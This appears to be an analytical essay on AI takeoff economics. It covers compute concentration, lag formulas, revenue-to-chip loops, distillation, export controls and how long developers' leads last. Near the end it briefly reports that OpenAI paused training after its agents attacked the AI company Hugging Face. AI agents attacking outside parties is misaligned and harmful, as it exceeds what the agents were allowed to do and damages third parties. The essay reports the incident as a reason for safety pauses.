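Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. Suppose the leader's AI does 1,000 times as much work as the leader's people, and the follower's AI does ten times as much as the follower's people. Under this assumption, the leader has 91 times the follower's total effective labour (1,001 against 11).

In an appendix, Sytsma treats AI as an imperfect substitute for human labour and finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible. But his formula covers only an elasticity of substitution σ above 1. At σ = 2, the leader in this example still has 61 times as much effective labour as the follower. Extending the formula to σ = 0.5, where tasks that only people can do limit output, gives the leader only 10% more. The leader could still benefit from better technology and from experience with AI, but deploying far more AI would earn it little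 extra income to reinvest.

Nobody knows which case will apply. The Carnegie Endowment's (2026) review of forecasts about AI and jobs attributes their sharp disagreements partly to the difficulty of predicting how well AI can substitute for human labour. Sytsma's earlier work suggests that partial substitution gives much weaker results. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) found that economies where AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce could grow 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045 than economies that used AI only as a tool, while partial use of agents brought smaller gains.

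Constant coefficients are an equally serious simplification. In the RAND model, a technology gap adds to its own growth at the same rate for 20 years, whereas software progress in Davidson and Houlden's median case soon starts to slow. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap would level off, though at a large size.

If technology has limits, a follower can eventually catch up with the leader's methods. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use it to gain something that lasts. Davidson's example is energy in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim most of the remaining solar energy before its rivals caught up.

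Because the coefficients are constant, no gap in the model is too large to reverse. A policy that changes the coefficients enough to make the lead fade will also work whether the gap is twofold or 50-fold. Late interventions do worse in the simulations because the gap is closer to the 100-fold line by the time they start. The model therefore doesn't show that a follower eventually loses the ability to respond, although that loss is part of Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage.

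The range for reinvestment probably biases the results in the opposite direction, making lasting leads too rare. Sytsma chose values of j to represent spending of 0.3% to 10% of national output on AI infrastructure. But if both blocs spend the same share of their income on hardware, a bloc with twice the income should eventually own twice the hardware. In the equation, this happens only if j equals f_h, which is at least 0.1. With j at 0.05 and f_h at 0.2, a bloc with twice the income ends up with only 19% more hardware.

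The model also leaves out misuse, loss of control, and failures of alignment, in which AI pursues goals its operators did not intend. A leader that paused to check its systems would give up some of its head start. If it did not pause, the wide deployment that helps it in the model would expose more of its economy to any failure.

Finally, the model's two actors are blocs of countries, so the results don't carry over directly to companies. Investors can pay for a company's chips long before it earns enough to buy them, so its hardware depends less on its income. Competing companies can also hire each other's staff and buy from the same suppliers, which should make technology gaps fade faster than they do between hostile blocs. But Davidson points out that a company is better coordinated than a country and could more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals.

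Davidson doubts that one company could outgrow the world, but doesn't rule it out. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then enough machinery to overtake the rest of the world's productive capital, worth about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of machines that could build more of themselves, and had nine months before rivals caught up, the machines would have to double every month. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, and thought the company would probably fail. He later thought its chances were better, because the AI available after a software intelligence explosion might build machines much faster.

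## Leads and catch-up among real developers

Training a system to classify ImageNet images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017, but better chips and algorithms had cut that to $5 by 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of this trend on a race between developers. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect gives every developer a better system for the same money, so the developers with the largest budgets keep reaching new levels first.

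### Catching up without overtaking

Pilz and colleagues write performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts money into FLOP, and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

Suppose three developers can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million on a training run, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every year. Training a system with some new ability would cost $2 billion today. The richest developer can afford it after one year, the middle one after 4.3 years and the poorest after 11. By the time the middle developer has it, the richest can train a system that would have cost $20 billion at the start.

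If everyone has the same methods, and compute grows at the same rate for everyone, the follower's lag is

lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ yearly growth rate of effective compute,

with the growth rate in natural logarithms. The table applies this to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, using two of the published rates of software progress.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Lag if both developers' compute stays constant | Lag if both developers' compute grows fourfold a year |
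|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7.5 months |

Two releases from April 2026 show both effects. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that scored 149.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, almost the same as GPT-5 had scored eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3, one day before DeepSeek's model.

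Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up with the leader if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget can no longer improve accuracy much. Rapidly diminishing returns have a similar effect. Even then, a leader may keep its customers because switching is inconvenient, or because small advantages decide the outcome, as in financial trading.

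The gap widens if leaders increase their spending faster than followers, or if they keep their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Some leaders also design their own chips, and probably pay less for them than outside customers do.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The table compares this total with Epoch AI's later estimates for the five leading developers.

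| Developer | Share of the world's AI compute, end of 2025 | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 7% | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta's laboratory | 6% | Meta's own, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 4% | Mostly its own |

Together the five used about 38%. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generation, and other uses. If new chips took six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million would have been in operation and the five would have used about half.

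Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, about a quarter. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, and part of the rest goes to advertising and other products.

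The AI Futures Project considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of AI compute. Individual Chinese developers have far less compute than the leading American ones. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

A developer's research compute also depends on how it divides its total. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, down from more than half in 2024. Anthropic had about a third fewer chips than OpenAI in late 2025, but could have matched OpenAI's research compute by using 73% of them for research. Anthropic's actual split isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which company had more research compute.

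### From revenue to chips

In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The following figures come from reports on it in Hindustan Times (*Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*) and The Indian Express (*What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*). Half-year figures in a prospectus are usually unaudited.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
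|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure costs | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Those costs as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |

(The net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which made headlines, came mostly from an accounting charge. Anthropic's rising value made investors' rights to convert loans into shares more expensive on paper.)

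Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while its spending on compute grew less than fourfold. If it had spent the same share of its revenue on compute as a year earlier, it would have spent about $33 billion. It probably had the money to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But chips were scarce, and the price of renting them rose about 30% in early 2026.

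In RAND's model, extra income becomes hardware at a constant rate, but real developers reserve chips years ahead with investors' money. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of Anthropic's agreements for chips, data centres and computing power, which total up to $807 billion over the coming decade, or about $80 billion a year. Some of these agreements are conditional. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, equivalent to $46 billion a year, so the company is relying on further growth. Mowshowitz reports that growth slowed in the third quarter.

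OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, and the evidence about its finances is weaker. Media reports put its cloud compute spending at $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Neither figure comes from audited accounts.

So far, the loop from revenue to chips has helped Anthropic, which had fewer chips, catch up with OpenAI because its sales were growing faster. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent about $6 billion on compute, or 48% of what OpenAI would spend in an average quarter under Brockman's plan.

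OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their compute faster than the rest of the world for long. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's total. For the two to keep quadrupling their compute, the world would have to more than double its investment in AI hardware every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion. Any developer that gained chips would also mostly be taking them from others.

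### How long leads last

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. No model since GPT-4 has led for as long as 100 days.

A company's lead can last longer than a model's because companies often surpass their own leading models. In Epoch AI's data, four OpenAI models in a row (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro) held the top place from April to November 2025. OpenAI led for seven months, although none of the four models led for more than about two.

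Many lead changes are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 missed first place by 0.3 points, when the uncertainty in each score was several points.

Developers without frontier-sized budgets stay months behind the leaders. Many release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists recent comparisons on particular skills, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability.

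| Follower | What the comparison measures | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Open-weight model GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's tests of hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
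| Open-weight model GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure is the shortest of three estimates of the lag. For this estimate, Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older frontier model is significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

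All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the time the follower needs to reach today's frontier can be different. Suppose the leader has been progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic. A follower that is seven months behind and still progresses at the old pace needs about 13 months to reach the leader's present level. If the leading company speeds up, the time a follower needs to reach the frontier could therefore grow much longer before the published lag changes much.

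Public scores also leave out models that developers keep to themselves. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, while its rival releases its own immediately, the published lag is three months too short. Open-weight models may look better than they are, because they tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

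### Cases where more chips did not bring the lead

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI led that month's ranking of AI models by Artificial Analysis (2026), and Meta came third. This is weak evidence against the models of takeoff, because the developer with the largest data centre doesn't necessarily have the most compute. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that xAI probably had the least compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025. In 2026 xAI also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

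xAI's Grok 4 is a harder case. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put its training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Grok 4 used 7.6 times as much compute but scored 2.9 points lower. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion of index points into compute, OpenAI got about 12 times as much out of each FLOP as xAI did. Even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of three, the two companies' methods were far from equally good.

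This counts against models in which all developers share the same software, such as Davidson's and GATE. It is compatible with models that give each developer its own level of software.

GPT-5 also probably used less training compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier and never reached the top of the index. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in 2025, so it was not short of chips, but it could use them for experiments, later stages of training or customers instead of a larger run. A forecast based on research compute could have allowed for the improvement, which a forecast based only on the size of the largest training run would have missed.

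Google DeepMind is perhaps the best test of whether total compute is enough to put a developer in the lead. At the end of 2025 it used about as much compute as OpenAI, and it had access to the chips of its parent company, which owned more than any other company. But nine months later it was not among the top three in Artificial Analysis's ranking, while Anthropic was first, though it had started the year with fewer chips. The estimate of Google DeepMind's compute is very uncertain, and Anthropic's compute grew quickly during 2026, but neither fact suggests that chips alone determined the ranking.

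The models don't really predict that a small advantage in compute would keep a developer in first place. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If both have equally good software and effective compute grows between 12-fold and 40-fold a year, as in the right-hand column of the first table, this gives OpenAI a lead of five to eight weeks. The median AI model stays in first place for about seven weeks, so the timing of releases can easily reverse such a lead. A tenfold difference in compute gives a much longer lead, and no developer at that disadvantage has led the index. Epoch AI found that American companies developed every frontier AI model since 2023. This fits the view that compute determines who can compete at all, although American developers also have other advantages, such as more money to attract researchers.

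### What followers can copy

The lag formula assumes that a follower already has the leader's methods. Some methods do spread quickly. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that something is possible saves a follower from using compute on ideas that don't work.

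Pilz and colleagues observe that unpublished methods spread mainly through staff who change employers. Researchers move both to and from the richer companies, but those companies pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

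Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's output, favours followers more clearly. Around four billion tokens (pieces of words) of output from DeepSeek's R1 provided useful training material for Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on one science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test.

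The gains across a wide range of abilities are smaller. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test. After distillation, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that training on a stronger model's output sometimes makes the weaker model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Models also learn to reason partly through their own trial and error, which still requires compute.

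Epoch AI's Anson Ho tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but doesn't close it. If it reduced the effective gap from tenfold to threefold, the lag in the fastest case of the first table would fall from 7.5 months to 3.6. Both figures are within or close to the range of measured lags, so we can't tell from them how much of the catching up comes from distillation. A leader can limit distillation by keeping its best model for internal use or for selected customers, but it would then have less revenue to spend on its next chips.

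### Export controls and pauses

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to limit Chinese developers' compute. Epoch AI thinks the gap in compute is unlikely to narrow much in the two or three years after April 2026, because of these controls and because China can't expand its own chip production quickly. Chinese developers can still smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and in the longer run China may make enough of its own.

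By the lag formula, widening a tenfold gap to twentyfold would add only two to three months to the follower's delay. That estimate understates the effect of the controls if the follower can't copy the leader's methods, because it would also have fewer chips for developing its own. The controls would matter still more once AI does most of the research, when a few extra months could cover most of a takeoff.

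Most of the models assume that developers use their chips as fast as they can, but in 2026 the leading developers sometimes chose not to. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a much broader pause, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to its prospectus.

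If a leader stops all research while its rivals continue, its lead shrinks by the length of the pause, so a two-week pause would remove a large part of a seven-week lead. The August pause probably shortened OpenAI's lead by less than its full length, because OpenAI could continue other research. The September pause set OpenAI back more per day, because it also stopped OpenAI from using its most capable models to do research with tools.

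The faster software is improving, the more capability the leader gives up by pausing to check a system. If software doubles every three months, a two-week pause means missing an 11% improvement. In Forethought's median case, software doubles every 11 days once AI has taken over the research, so the same pause would mean missing a 2.4-fold improvement.

This gives each developer a reason to wait for the others to slow down first. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. If the American developers paused together, the order among them would stay the same, but their lead over everyone else would shrink. A three-month pause would cut their average lead over Chinese developers from seven months to four, the smallest gap that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The lead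 would shrink by less if Chinese progress depends on copying new American models, because there would be fewer to copy during the pause.
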